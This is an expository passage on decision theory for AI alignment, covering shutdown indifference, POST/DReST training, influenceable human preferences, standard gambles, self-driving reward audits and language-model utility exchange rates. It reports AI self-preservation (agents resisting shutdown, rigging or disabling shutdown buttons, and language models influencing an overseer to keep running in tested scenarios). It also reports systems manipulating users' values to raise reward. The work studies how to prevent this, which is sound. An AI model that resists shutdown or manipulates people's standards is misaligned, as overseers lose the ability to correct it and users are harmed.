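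This method still can't compare groups of worlds that no stated preference connects. Moving a whole group up or down leaves every gap within it unchanged, so Armstrong sets the groups' averages equal. The comfortable and poor worlds would again have the same average if nobody had compared them. A safer program would stop and ask the person how much better or worse a world in one group is than a world in the other, since one answer would fix the groups' relative levels.

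### Compensating a system for being switched off

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a scenario in which someone holds a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI would have a reason to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong's solution was to make the AI indifferent to the explosion. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) extends this to a family of methods, including ways to move a system from one reward function to another without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the change.

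*Indifference utility functions* gives a compact version. Suppose a warehouse robot has a utility function u that counts the parcels it sorts. If staff press a button, the robot should switch to another utility function, v, which rewards it for shutting down safely. The switch fails with a small probability ε. The robot's score is u unless someone presses the button and the switch works, in which case it is v + C, where

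C = E(u | pressed, switch fails) − E(v | pressed, switch works).

Say the robot expects to sort 40 parcels if the switch fails, and a safe shutdown scores 1. With no compensation and a 5% chance of failure, a press is worth 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 1 = 2.95, so the robot would give up as many as 37 parcels to prevent one. With compensation, C is 39 and

E(score | pressed) = ε × 40 + (1 − ε) × (1 + 39) = 40.

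The failure rate cancels out. The robot values a button press exactly as if the button did nothing, so it has no reason to prevent or cause one. C is a state shift chosen to cancel an incentive, and it doesn't affect how the robot ranks different ways of shutting down after the switch.

The compensation also has unwanted effects. Suppose the robot can leave a heavy load hanging from a crane, where it would fall if the robot shut down. A shutdown then scores −50 instead of 1. C rises from 39 to 90 to make up for this, and a press is still worth 40. The robot therefore has no reason to prepare for a shutdown, even if one is almost certain to come.

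Indifference also gives the robot no reason to protect the button. If removing the button's cable frees enough space to sort one more parcel, the robot will remove it. It won't spend anything on repairing a broken button, and it will build helper robots without buttons if they are slightly cheaper. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues called a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. They wanted such a system to tolerate being altered or switched off, avoid manipulating its programmers, repair its safety measures and preserve the programmers' control as it changes. They concluded that no proposal had yet been shown to do all of this.

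They also described a problem called *managing the news*. In the version they analysed, the compensation for a press equals what the system would expect if nobody had pressed the button. Suppose the warehouse's conveyor belt has a 50% chance of working. The robot sorts 100 parcels if it works and 20 if it doesn't, so it expects 60. If the robot rigs the button to go off exactly when the belt is broken, no press means the belt is working, and the robot expects 100. The compensation for a press is therefore also 100, so the robot's expected score rises from 60 to 100 even though it sorts no more parcels. The formula with a randomly failing switch avoids this because it takes into account that a press means the belt is broken. The compensation then brings the score only to 20, and the average stays at 60.

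*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple version in which the compensation, C, equals whatever the system expects once it has reached the button. If the robot expects 40 parcels on a route past the button and 41 on a route around it, it will still go around. If a programmer sets C by hand, the robot will try to get someone to press the button when C is too large and try to stop them when C is too small.

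### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Indifference is fragile because the two sides have to be exactly equal. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes leaving the comparison undefined instead, which means giving up the completeness axiom. A trajectory's length is the number of steps before the agent is shut down. Under *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), an agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

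Slightly improving one option can distinguish indifference from a lack of any comparison. Suppose someone picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, but prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. If they are indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, they should choose mint with chips over pistachio. If they still pick at random, Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. No single utility function can represent it, because pistachio would need the same utility as both plain mint and mint with chips, even though mint with chips must have a higher utility than plain mint.

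When people have no preference between two options, a large enough change to one of them usually creates a preference. Adding raisins to the mint, for example, would make Thornley choose pistachio. Under POST, no change is large enough to create a preference between runs of different lengths. An indifferent warehouse robot would start resisting shutdown to gain one extra parcel, but a POST robot would still choose at random between a two-hour run and a three-hour run even if the longer one offered a thousand more parcels.

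A robot that chooses at random between lengths might also resist shutdown at random. Thornley answers that capable agents always choose between lotteries in which every length has some chance, never between guaranteed lengths. He adds the condition that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them, just as someone who doesn't mind which flavour a wheel lands on won't bribe the person spinning it. With some further assumptions, this leads to *Neutrality*, meaning the agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another.

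In his example, a badly trained agent cares only about paperclips and can allow or resist a shutdown.

| | Total if shut down after one step | Total if shut down after two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist. A neutral agent allows the shutdown, because resisting costs it a paperclip at either length.

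This is dominance reasoning, with trajectory lengths as the columns of the decision table, and it can go wrong when an action changes the probabilities of the columns. Suppose a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. Whether or not you come back to a smashed windscreen, you would rather have kept the $10, but paying makes a smashed windscreen less likely. Thornley replies that you prefer losing $10 and having an intact windscreen to keeping the money and having a smashed one. The POST agent has no such preference between a longer trajectory and a shorter one.

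Neutrality doesn't cover every case of resistance. The agent might build a factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the best site. Or it might take surviving after resistance as evidence of its own power, and so expect 10 paperclips in that case instead of 2. Neither resisting nor not resisting is then better at both lengths, so Neutrality doesn't determine which the agent chooses. Thornley argues that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so such an agent would put few resources into resisting and would rarely succeed.

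### The comparison that remains

Neutrality also doesn't settle many ordinary choices. Suppose an agent can make $1 for its user now or invest and make $3 at the second step, with a 1% chance of being shut down before then. Taking the money now is better if the shutdown comes early, and investing is better if it doesn't. Thornley derives a stronger principle, *Neutrality+*, under which the agent adds up its expected utilities at each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. Taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

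This sum requires a difference comparison between lengths. If a dollar counted more than twice as much in a short trajectory as in a long one, the agent would take the money now. Thornley sets the relative scale with a pair of coin tosses:

- an even chance of a short trajectory with $1 or a long one with nothing
- an even chance of a short trajectory with nothing or a long one with $1

Training the agent to be indifferent between the two lotteries makes a dollar count equally at both lengths. The small-improvement test is also needed here. If the agent still picks at random when the $1 in the first lottery is raised to $2, it has a preferential gap and the scale is not yet fixed.

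A constant added to the utilities at one length cancels out, as it does under expected utility, so Neutrality+ leaves out only comparisons of utility levels between lengths. A neutral agent never gives anything up to keep running, however much good it could do with the extra time, just as one version of the health assistant never recommended prevention.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to this loss. In one of his examples, an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two steps, or five if it presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. An agent trained to be neutral presses it only half the time, and would still do so if the longer game offered a million coins. Thorstad also argues that the case for catastrophic resistance to shutdown needs more evidence, so the loss may not be worth accepting. Thornley intends POST as a fallback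 in case an agent's other goals turn out wrong. In that case, extra running time could be harmful, and an estimate of its value based on the agent's goals would be unreliable.

### Training an agent to choose at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for training POST agents, called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories* (DReST). The agent plays the same small game many times in a row without remembering earlier runs. In run i, collecting a coin of value c earns

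λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here n is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most it could collect at the chosen length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

With two lengths and λ = 0.8, the multiplier in the second run is 0.89 if the agent repeats its first length and 1.12 if it switches. After ten runs of the same length, the multiplier is 0.33 for repeating it and 3.05 for switching. An agent with a memory could alternate, but an agent without one can only set a probability p of choosing the longer run. The chance that two runs differ in length is 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½.

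Dividing by m gives a perfect short run and a perfect long run the same reward before the multiplier. This is similar to giving each of Armstrong's chains a length of 1, and it also implies a difference comparison. If the agent can collect at most 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one, each unit of coin value counts twice as much in the short run.

After the first tests on very simple agents, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with the standard reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and A2C in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The agents collected coins in small grids, each with a button that delayed shutdown, so an agent could choose a short or long episode. The table shows results on new grids, averaged over five training runs. "Usefulness" is the share of coins an agent collected out of those available in an episode of the length it chose. "Randomness" is 0 if the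 agent always chose the same length and 1 if it chose both equally often.

| Training | Usefulness | Randomness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The DReST agents' higher usefulness surprised the researchers. Agents with the ordinary reward did better on the training grids, so a likely explanation is that random choices kept the DReST agents from overfitting. But the usefulness measure doesn't count the coins an agent loses by choosing a length with fewer of them, the loss that worries Thorstad.

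A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, was also trained with the DReST reward on written versions of the game. In 1,000 test questions, it chose the best long option 436 times and the best short option 564 times, and never chose a worse one. Another 100 questions gave models the option of influencing a human overseer in order to keep running. A model trained with an ordinary reward did so 91% of the time, and the DReST model did so 47% of the time. A model that had merely learned to choose at random between the two options in each question would score about the same as the DReST model.

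A LessWrong post also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes a newer version of the experiments that addresses this problem. The researchers trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 questions about trajectories whose lengths were certain, then tested them on 500 questions about lotteries. In each test question, the model could make a later shutdown more likely. Doing so raised its expected score but lowered its score at every length, as in the paperclip example.

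| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing the shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions where this was the model's likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

More randomness alone would have moved these averages towards 50%. Qwen's average went past 50% and Llama's moved further away from it, so training on guaranteed lengths did carry over to lotteries. But a fully neutral agent would have scored zero, and a Qwen model that sampled its answers would still have tried to delay the shutdown in about three in ten cases.

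Answers to the control questions suggest that the two models learned different things. Neutrality permits influencing the shutdown when doing so would raise the score at every length. Qwen favoured it in those cases, but Llama was still reluctant, so Llama may have learned to avoid influencing shutdowns at all. That might be welcome in practice, but it isn't what the theory predicts. All of these tests used multiple-choice questions with stated scores, not agents that could resist a real shutdown.

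### Can someone exploit the gap?

Critics of incomplete preferences argue that they expose an agent to a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Suppose a POST robot is due to sort 50 parcels in a three-hour run, and someone offers it a two-hour run with 30 parcels instead. It has no preference between the two, so it may accept. If someone then offers it a three-hour run with 40 parcels, it may accept again, even though it prefers the 50-parcel run it started with. A capable agent might notice this danger and protect itself by filling in the missing preferences, including one about when it is shut down.

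The collector with circular preferences among three paintings wanted to make every swap, while the robot is merely free to make them. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses this distinction to define an agent as unexploitable if its preferences never force it through a losing series of trades. It proves that agents with incomplete preferences can meet this standard by following a suitable choice rule.

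Thornley relies on *resolute choice*, which means making a plan and sticking to it. A robot that has passed up 50 parcels in three hours can later refuse 40 parcels in three hours. Some philosophers call this irrational because they think a preference between two options shouldn't depend on what happened earlier. Thornley replies that a designer only needs to know whether an agent can behave this way, and it clearly can.

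That reply answers the charge of irrationality, but resolute choice can bring back a preference about length. Suppose the robot starts with 40 parcels in two hours, swaps them for 50 in three hours, and is then offered 30 in two hours. Following its plan, it refuses, because it already gave up 40 parcels in the same time. It now chooses the longer run every time, which counts as a preference for that run under Thornley's own behavioural definition.

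His stronger defence is that these trades involve lengths that are known for certain, which agents in the real world rarely face. When every length has some chance of occurring, an agent that follows Neutrality+ can rank all its options by adding up their utilities. Each trade it prefers raises that sum, so no series of such trades can leave it with something worse than it started with. This defence requires the agent to follow Neutrality+ reliably, and Cullen and colleagues have left that question for future experiments.

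## When people's standards change with the state

Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Weeks later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. If the assistant has spent those weeks soothing her worries about her health, she may be happy with the burger, partly because of that reassurance. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use this case to ask which of a person's standards an AI system should serve when it can influence those standards.

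Alice's case differs from ordinary state-dependent utility. A man who wants breakfast when he is hungry but not when he is full has a single standard. Whether hungry or full, he agrees that breakfast is worth more to a hungry man, so one payoff table describes him. Describing Alice takes two tables, because she scores the same burger badly at first and well later. We can distinguish the two cases by asking the person, in each state, to judge the outcomes in both states.

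In practice, changes in a person's standards are hard to separate from other changes in the person. Someone with false beliefs about what is in the burger may not have changed standards, but methods that learn reward functions from feedback tend to mix beliefs, moods and appetites with preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore use θ for a person's whole "cognitive state", meaning anything about the person that affects how they evaluate the system's behaviour.

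### A reward function that can change

Their model, a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, adds two things to the usual one. There is a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each standard θ, and the rule for what happens next covers the standard as well as the rest of the state:

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

An action can therefore change both the world and how the person judges it.

Because a full world state includes the person's standard, θ, a designer can write a single reward function that takes θ as an input. The designer still has to decide whether to score a step that changes θ to θ′ by θ, by θ′ or by some other standard. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary reward function can express that decision, provided that the state records the whole history.

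### Initial, current and final standards

One example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek wants more than anything to be a poet, but if he becomes one he will hate it. His AI assistant can motivate him to write or leave him alone.

In a three-day version, Derek starts out ambitious and gives 10 to a day of writing and 0 to a day without it. On any day when he writes, he has the standard of a practising poet, which gives −10 to a day of writing and 0 to a day without it. On any other day, he has the ambitious standard.

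| What Derek does | Score by his initial standard | Score by his current standard each day | Score by his final standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes every day | **30** | −30 | −30 |
| Never writes | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Writes for two days, then stops | 20 | −20 | **20** |

A different policy scores best under each of the three standards, and no other sequence beats the best score in any column. The best policy under the final standard is the strangest. The assistant makes Derek spend two days writing, which he hates, then lets him stop, so that his old ambition returns and he looks back on those days with approval.

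Sometimes two of the standards agree. In another example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. By his original standard, each exposure scores −100 and each step without one scores 10. By the conspiracy theorist's standard, an exposure scores 100 and a step without one scores −100. Over three steps:

| What the system does | Initial standard | Current standard | Final standard |
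|---|---|---|---|
| Never exposes Bob | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Exposes him every time | −300 | 100 | 300 |

The current and final standards both favour exposure because Bob converts after one step. From then on, his current standard is also his final one, so the two give different scores only for the first exposure. Two later scores of 100 are enough to outweigh the loss from that exposure.

Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but she is glad of it once she has energy. Many people who side with the original Bob would side with the later Diana. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no general formula for choosing a standard can give both answers. The model could include more facts about what makes a change legitimate, but someone would first have to identify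 those facts and decide how much each one matters.

### A constant that no longer cancels

Scoring each step by the person's current standard also requires comparing score levels between standards. Suppose a person gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, but after being influenced gives them 25 and 20. Being left alone scores 5 more under both standards. Over three steps, leaving the person alone scores 15, while influencing them twice and then leaving them alone scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximises the total will therefore influence the person, even though both standards rank being influenced lower.

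The extra 20 doesn't cancel because the system affects which standard applies, just as preventive care affects the chance of serious illness. If the 20 represents a real gain in happiness, there is a case for influencing people's standards, although Carroll and colleagues would still respect a judgement that both standards share. If influenced people merely give more generous ratings, the system is changing people to exploit an arbitrary zero point.

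Asking people to report their feelings more strongly would not determine the scale. The original Bob could strengthen his objection from −100 to −1,000 to prevent his conversion, but the converted Bob could raise his approval in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring a trajectory when standards can change. Several depend on what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

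| Objective | Standard that scores each step | Unwanted influence | Welcome change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The current one | Often rewarded, as with Bob | Discouraged if it makes people harder to please |
| Final reward | The one in force at the end | Rewarded even more freely, since earlier objections don't count | Discouraged if it leads to a harsher final verdict |
| Initial reward | The one in force at the start | Sometimes rewarded, as with Derek | Blocked if the initial standard opposes it |
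| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Sometimes rewarded, as with Derek | No credit for improving on those standards |
| Constrained real-time | The current one, with no change to how standards would have evolved | Ruled out | Blocked if the system would cause it |
| Myopic | The current one, looking one step ahead | Sometimes rewarded, as with clickbait | Missed if it takes time to pay off |
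| Privileged | One that the designer picks | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every standard the system could bring about | Ruled out if any of them objects | Blocked if any of them objects |

Under initial reward, the system gains nothing by making people easier to please, but it may still be unsafe. Derek's initial standard favours turning him into an unhappy poet. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his standard, it will keep exposing him to conspiracy theories, even if he later begins to change his mind. Relearning the standard periodically may not help, because a person the system has kept in one frame of mind will endorse the same standard again.

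Changing how far ahead the system looks doesn't solve the problem either. A system that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait, which attracts users now but disillusions them later. One that looks further ahead may avoid clickbait, but slower kinds of influence can then increase its reward. Carroll and colleagues prove that this happens in deterministic settings with two standards and no way back to the original. If the best long-run average reward after the standards change exceeds the best without the change, a system maximising real-time reward over a long enough period will always cause the change.

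*Unambiguous desirability* is their own proposal. A policy π qualifies only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every standard θ that the system could bring about.

Among the policies that qualify, the system picks one that cannot be improved by one standard without becoming worse by another. This rule resembles dominance, with standards in the columns, so it never compares one standard's numbers with another's. It permits some influence on people. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

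For Bob and Diana, however, only doing nothing satisfies the rule. The rule can also exclude an action because of standards that would exist only if the system created them. Even if the original Bob would welcome a course on checking sources, the rule could exclude it because he would object if he became a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that a straightforward solution may not exist. Their small examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. However, Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every standard and how it changes, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help friends whose values are changing, without any theory of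 how to do it.

Training methods already favour some standards, usually without anyone having chosen them. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time resembles real-time reward. RLHF resembles final reward if evaluators judge a response after it may have swayed them, or myopic reward if each response counts as one step. Learning a user's preferences once and then optimising long conversations for them resembles initial reward. These matches depend on simplifying assumptions about whose standards change and when. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes up this analysis and stresses that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count.

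### Weighting past, present and future selves

Instead of picking one standard, we could average them. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and the self making a decision as acting for the group. The group's utility for a world state s is a weighted average of what the selves in that state think of it:

U(s) = Σ αᵢ · Uᵢ(s), where the weights αᵢ add up to 1.

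The person then maximises expected utility using their present probabilities.

In Pettigrew's main example, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She expects police work to make her value conformity more and conservation work to leave her values unchanged.

| | Value to her present self | Value to the future self who has that job |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation officer | 5 | 5 |

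Suppose she gives her past selves no weight, her present self a weight of α and her future self the rest. Police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α), and conservation work scores 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7.

This calculation requires the utilities of all her selves to share a unit and a zero. Doubling the police officer's utilities would raise the threshold from 5/7 to 15/17. Subtracting 6 from all of them would lower the 10 to 4, and Aneri should then never join the police, even though neither self's preferences have changed. The zero matters because the police officer self exists only if Aneri takes that job.

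Pettigrew rejects several ways of fixing the scale. If everyone's worst outcome were set at 0 and their best at 1, a man would come to value lemon ice cream more just by imagining worse and worse disasters. Looking for outcomes that both of Aneri's selves value equally also fails, because a full description of any outcome includes her job, which they value differently.

His own solution compares changes in value over time with gaps in value at one time. Suppose Aneri's present self values police work at 3 and unemployment at −4, a gap of 7. If her later self judges that police work has risen in value by as much as that old gap, it is now worth 3 + 7 = 10. A similar judgement about another outcome completes the scale. It is reasonable to ask this of someone who has lived through the change and remembers how she used to feel. But Aneri needs the answer before she chooses, so she has to predict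 what her later self would say, perhaps by asking serving officers.

### Objections to the weights

Even with a common scale, the choice may depend entirely on how much weight each self gets. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that Pettigrew's theory puts almost no rational constraint on these weights and so gives little guidance. In one example, Fernando can make a binding promise to give a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows that in retirement he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, which favours the promise. But Fernanda wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later, so the same reasoning favours the portraits in her case. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to the morally better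 values, and notes that the theory allows that too.

Pettigrew accepts much of this. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he argues that we owe some weight to our future selves because our decisions affect them, and to our past selves if we benefit from their sacrifices. But he argues that these duties don't determine the exact weights.

Pettigrew also acknowledges that the recommendation can depend on how finely we describe the states. Suppose a future parent will be 75% sure that an adopted child is an introvert, and will value having an introverted child at 6 and an extroverted one at −10. By that parent's probabilities, adopting is worth 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 10 = 2. If the person deciding today would still consider the two types equally likely, adopting is worth −2 by today's probabilities. If not adopting is worth 1, whether adopting is better depends on whether we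 average over the two types before or after combining the selves. Pettigrew replies that we should describe states in enough detail that no past, present or possible future self would care about anything further.

Carroll and colleagues raise two other problems. Someone who reconsiders the weights at each decision may make plans and then abandon them. A person's present utilities may also already include concern for future selves, which the weights would then count twice. For instance, the original Bob's −100 may already reflect that he would later be a happy conspiracy theorist.

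An AI system using this method would also have to decide how much weight to give selves that it had created. If Bob's original standard has weight α and the conspiracy theorist's has weight 1 − α, exposing him three times scores −300α + 300(1 − α), compared with 30 for leaving him alone. Exposure scores higher whenever α is below 0.45. Pettigrew's book is about people choosing for themselves. He later proposed a stricter test for nudges by others, which requires the person to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Unambiguous desirability extends that test to whole policies.

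## Stating a trade-off as an indifference point

The health assistant should recommend its preventive treatment if a treated serious illness is more than 50 points worse than a harmless one. Few patients could judge this, because the points mean nothing outside the payoff table. But they can say which of two risks they would rather take, and other people can disagree with that specific choice.

### The standard gamble

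Health economists ask such questions with the *standard gamble*, which works like the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. The interviewer looks for the chance p of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, that makes the gamble exactly as good as a middling outcome for certain. With the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0,

u(middling) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

In an example from *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, a patient chooses between a good breast reconstruction for certain and a gamble with a 95% chance of an excellent one and a 5% chance of a poor one. If she takes the gamble, the interviewer lowers the 95% to 90%, and keeps lowering it until she prefers the certain result.

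For the health assistant, the best outcome is a harmless illness at home, the worst is an untreated serious illness, and the middling one is a treated serious illness. Treating a serious illness is worth 100 points. If a treated serious illness is D points worse than a harmless one, the best outcome is 100 + D points above the worst, so

p = 100 / (100 + D).

| Patient is indifferent at p = | Implied D | Is prevention worthwhile? |
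|---|---|---|
| 33% | 200 | Yes |
| 67% | 50 | Break-even |
| 90% | 11 | No |

The earlier example that favoured prevention set D at 200. A patient with that payoff table would give up certain treatment for a gamble with a two-in-three chance of going untreated. A doctor who finds this absurd now has a reason to reject the 200, and anyone whose answer is above 67% should turn down the preventive treatment too. (The gamble is hypothetical, like Mr Smith's state–prize lotteries.)

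### Checking the answer with a second gamble

A single answer doesn't show whether the patient understood the question. *A Spanish value set for the SF-6D based on the SF-12 v1* describes a different gamble, which can serve as a check. Respondents compare two gambles instead of a gamble and a certainty. One gives full health with probability p and death otherwise. The other gives an even chance of full health or the health state h. With full health at 1 and death at 0, a respondent is indifferent when

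p = 0.5 + 0.5 × u(h), so u(h) = 2p − 1.

An answer below 50% gives h a negative utility, which means the respondent considers h worse than death. The ordinary standard gamble cannot produce a negative utility.

A patient who answered 90% to the first question should answer 95% to the second. If she says 85%, her second answer implies a utility of 0.7 instead of 0.9. Both utilities are above 0.67, so neither supports prevention. If she says 80%, her second answer implies a utility of 0.6, which does support prevention, so the decision depends on which answer the designer believes.

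A gap in this direction would not be surprising. Many people in Allais's ticket example chose the sure $2,400, and someone who shares their preference for certainty will demand a high p before giving up a certain outcome, whereas the second question contains no certain outcome to give up.

### Running the gamble in reverse

Anyone with a copy of a reward function can calculate its indifference points without interviewing anybody. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this for self-driving cars trained by reinforcement learning. Their method has four steps:

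1. Choose three trajectories: a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked.
2. Add up the rewards along each one to get its return, G.
3. Find the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return: G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).
4. Convert p into a distance: kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × the length of a trip.

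In the last step, p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half-trip before the crash. Adding a constant to all three returns, or multiplying them by the same positive factor, doesn't change p. Potential shaping doesn't change p either if the trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task.

In an example from Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a successful trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so driving is better than staying parked. Driving remains better until the car crashes on one trip in six. If trips are 10 kilometres long, that is a crash every 55 kilometres, which most people would recognise as terrible driving, though they couldn't see the problem from the −50 alone.

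Knox warns that some training software clips rewards to a fixed range, so even a huge penalty may not work as intended. Suppose arriving scores 1 and crashing scores −1,000,000. On 10-kilometre trips, the indifference point is about 10 million kilometres per crash. If the software clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the penalty shrinks to 1 and the indifference point falls to 15 kilometres per crash.

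The method also works outside driving. The middle trajectory should be something the system can do with certainty, often by doing nothing, and the other two should be the good and bad results of taking a risk. For instance, a video-game player could finish a level now, or try for more points and risk running out of time.

### What the driving audit found

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and worked out the details of ten reward functions, mostly by writing to the papers' authors. The calculation was possible for nine of the ten.

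- Seven gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. Under these functions, a car should drive even if it is certain to crash, so there is no indifference point. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)
- The other two ranked the three trajectories correctly but tolerated far too many crashes.
- None of the nine required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The strictest would approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often.

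The human figures come from crashes reported to the police. Among American drivers, 16- and 17-year-olds crash most often per kilometre and people in their fifties least often. The figure for drunk teenagers is based on multiplying the teenage crash risk by 37. American law allows teenagers to drive and forbids drunk driving, so these groups give very rough bounds on the risk that society accepts. People don't report every minor collision, so the human figures understate crash risk, but that is unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold gap.

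The published formulas show how such results arise. One, which Knox reproduces, awarded up to 1 point per step for speed and deducted 10 for a collision, so ten steps at 80 km/h offset the penalty for a crash. Another deducted 50 points for either a collision or running out of time.

Nobody seems to have chosen these risk levels deliberately. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. This tends to favour light crash penalties, because a car that has barely learned to drive crashes constantly, and with a realistic penalty it might learn never to move.

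That is also the main argument for leaving the penalties low. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. Either way, the final reward function has the right indifference point. A penalty that suits the car early in training becomes too lenient later, because the car crashes less often and its expected penalty falls.

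The audited papers date from 2017 to 2020 and describe research projects, so the results are weak evidence about self-driving cars now on the road. Later research still used simple penalties. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a dozen papers whose safety term is a fixed deduction for a collision and zero otherwise. Other designs make the penalty depend on the car's speed at impact, or penalise near-collisions as well. The review also notes that the main industry safety standards don't define safety in a way that designers could build into a reward function.

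A required distance per crash would be one such definition, but a crude one, because it counts a scraped bumper the same as a death. People would also disagree about the number, partly because a trip puts pedestrians at risk without giving them the benefit that passengers get.

### Exchange rates inferred from language models

A language model has no formula to audit, but researchers can ask it to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two states of the world at a time and asked the model which it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They asked each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order, and fitted a utility to every outcome so that larger gaps in utility predicted more consistent choices. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, these utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92% of pairs not used in the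 fitting, compared with 50% for random answers.

To find exchange rates, they used outcomes of the form "N units of X", such as a number of lives saved in one country, and fitted a curve for each X:

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b.

The exchange rate between two goods is the pair of quantities, one of each good, that have equal utility. For GPT-4o, about 10 American lives had the same utility as 1 Japanese life. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

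Mazeika and colleagues also ran a version of the standard gamble's consistency test. They compared the utility a model gave to a lottery with the average utility of its prizes, and found that the two were closer in more capable models.

The rankings are better supported than the size of the exchange rates. If two countries have the same a but different values of b, the curves meet when

N₁/N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁)/a).

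The utility gap is in the exponent, so modest changes in the gap cause large changes in the rate. A rate of 10 falls to 3.2 if the gap halves and to 1.8 if it shrinks to a quarter.

Changes in wording can easily have that much effect. In the original question, the model picks which state of the world is preferable, and it may treat the options as two pieces of news, without assuming that choosing one group means letting the other die. One critic reran the GPT-4o experiment with options that also stated who would die, and the rate fell from about 6 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. Mazeika replied that the new wording describes different world states, and added that rates also move much closer to 1 when models can reason before answering. Both points are fair, but they make it hard to treat 10 to 1 as the rate at which the model would trade lives. If a system really had to choose whom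 to save, it would be clear that the others would die, and the system would probably have time to reason.

Mazeika and colleagues did test other changes in wording, including translation, and found that the utilities stayed strongly correlated. But utilities can correlate strongly across very different outcomes even when individual rates change a lot. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) examined how much money models would accept to put up with an inconvenience on a user's behalf. Switching the prompt from English to another language usually raised the amount, sometimes a hundredfold. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), translating 18 dilemmas into English changed the probability of a given choice by about 20 percentage points on average.

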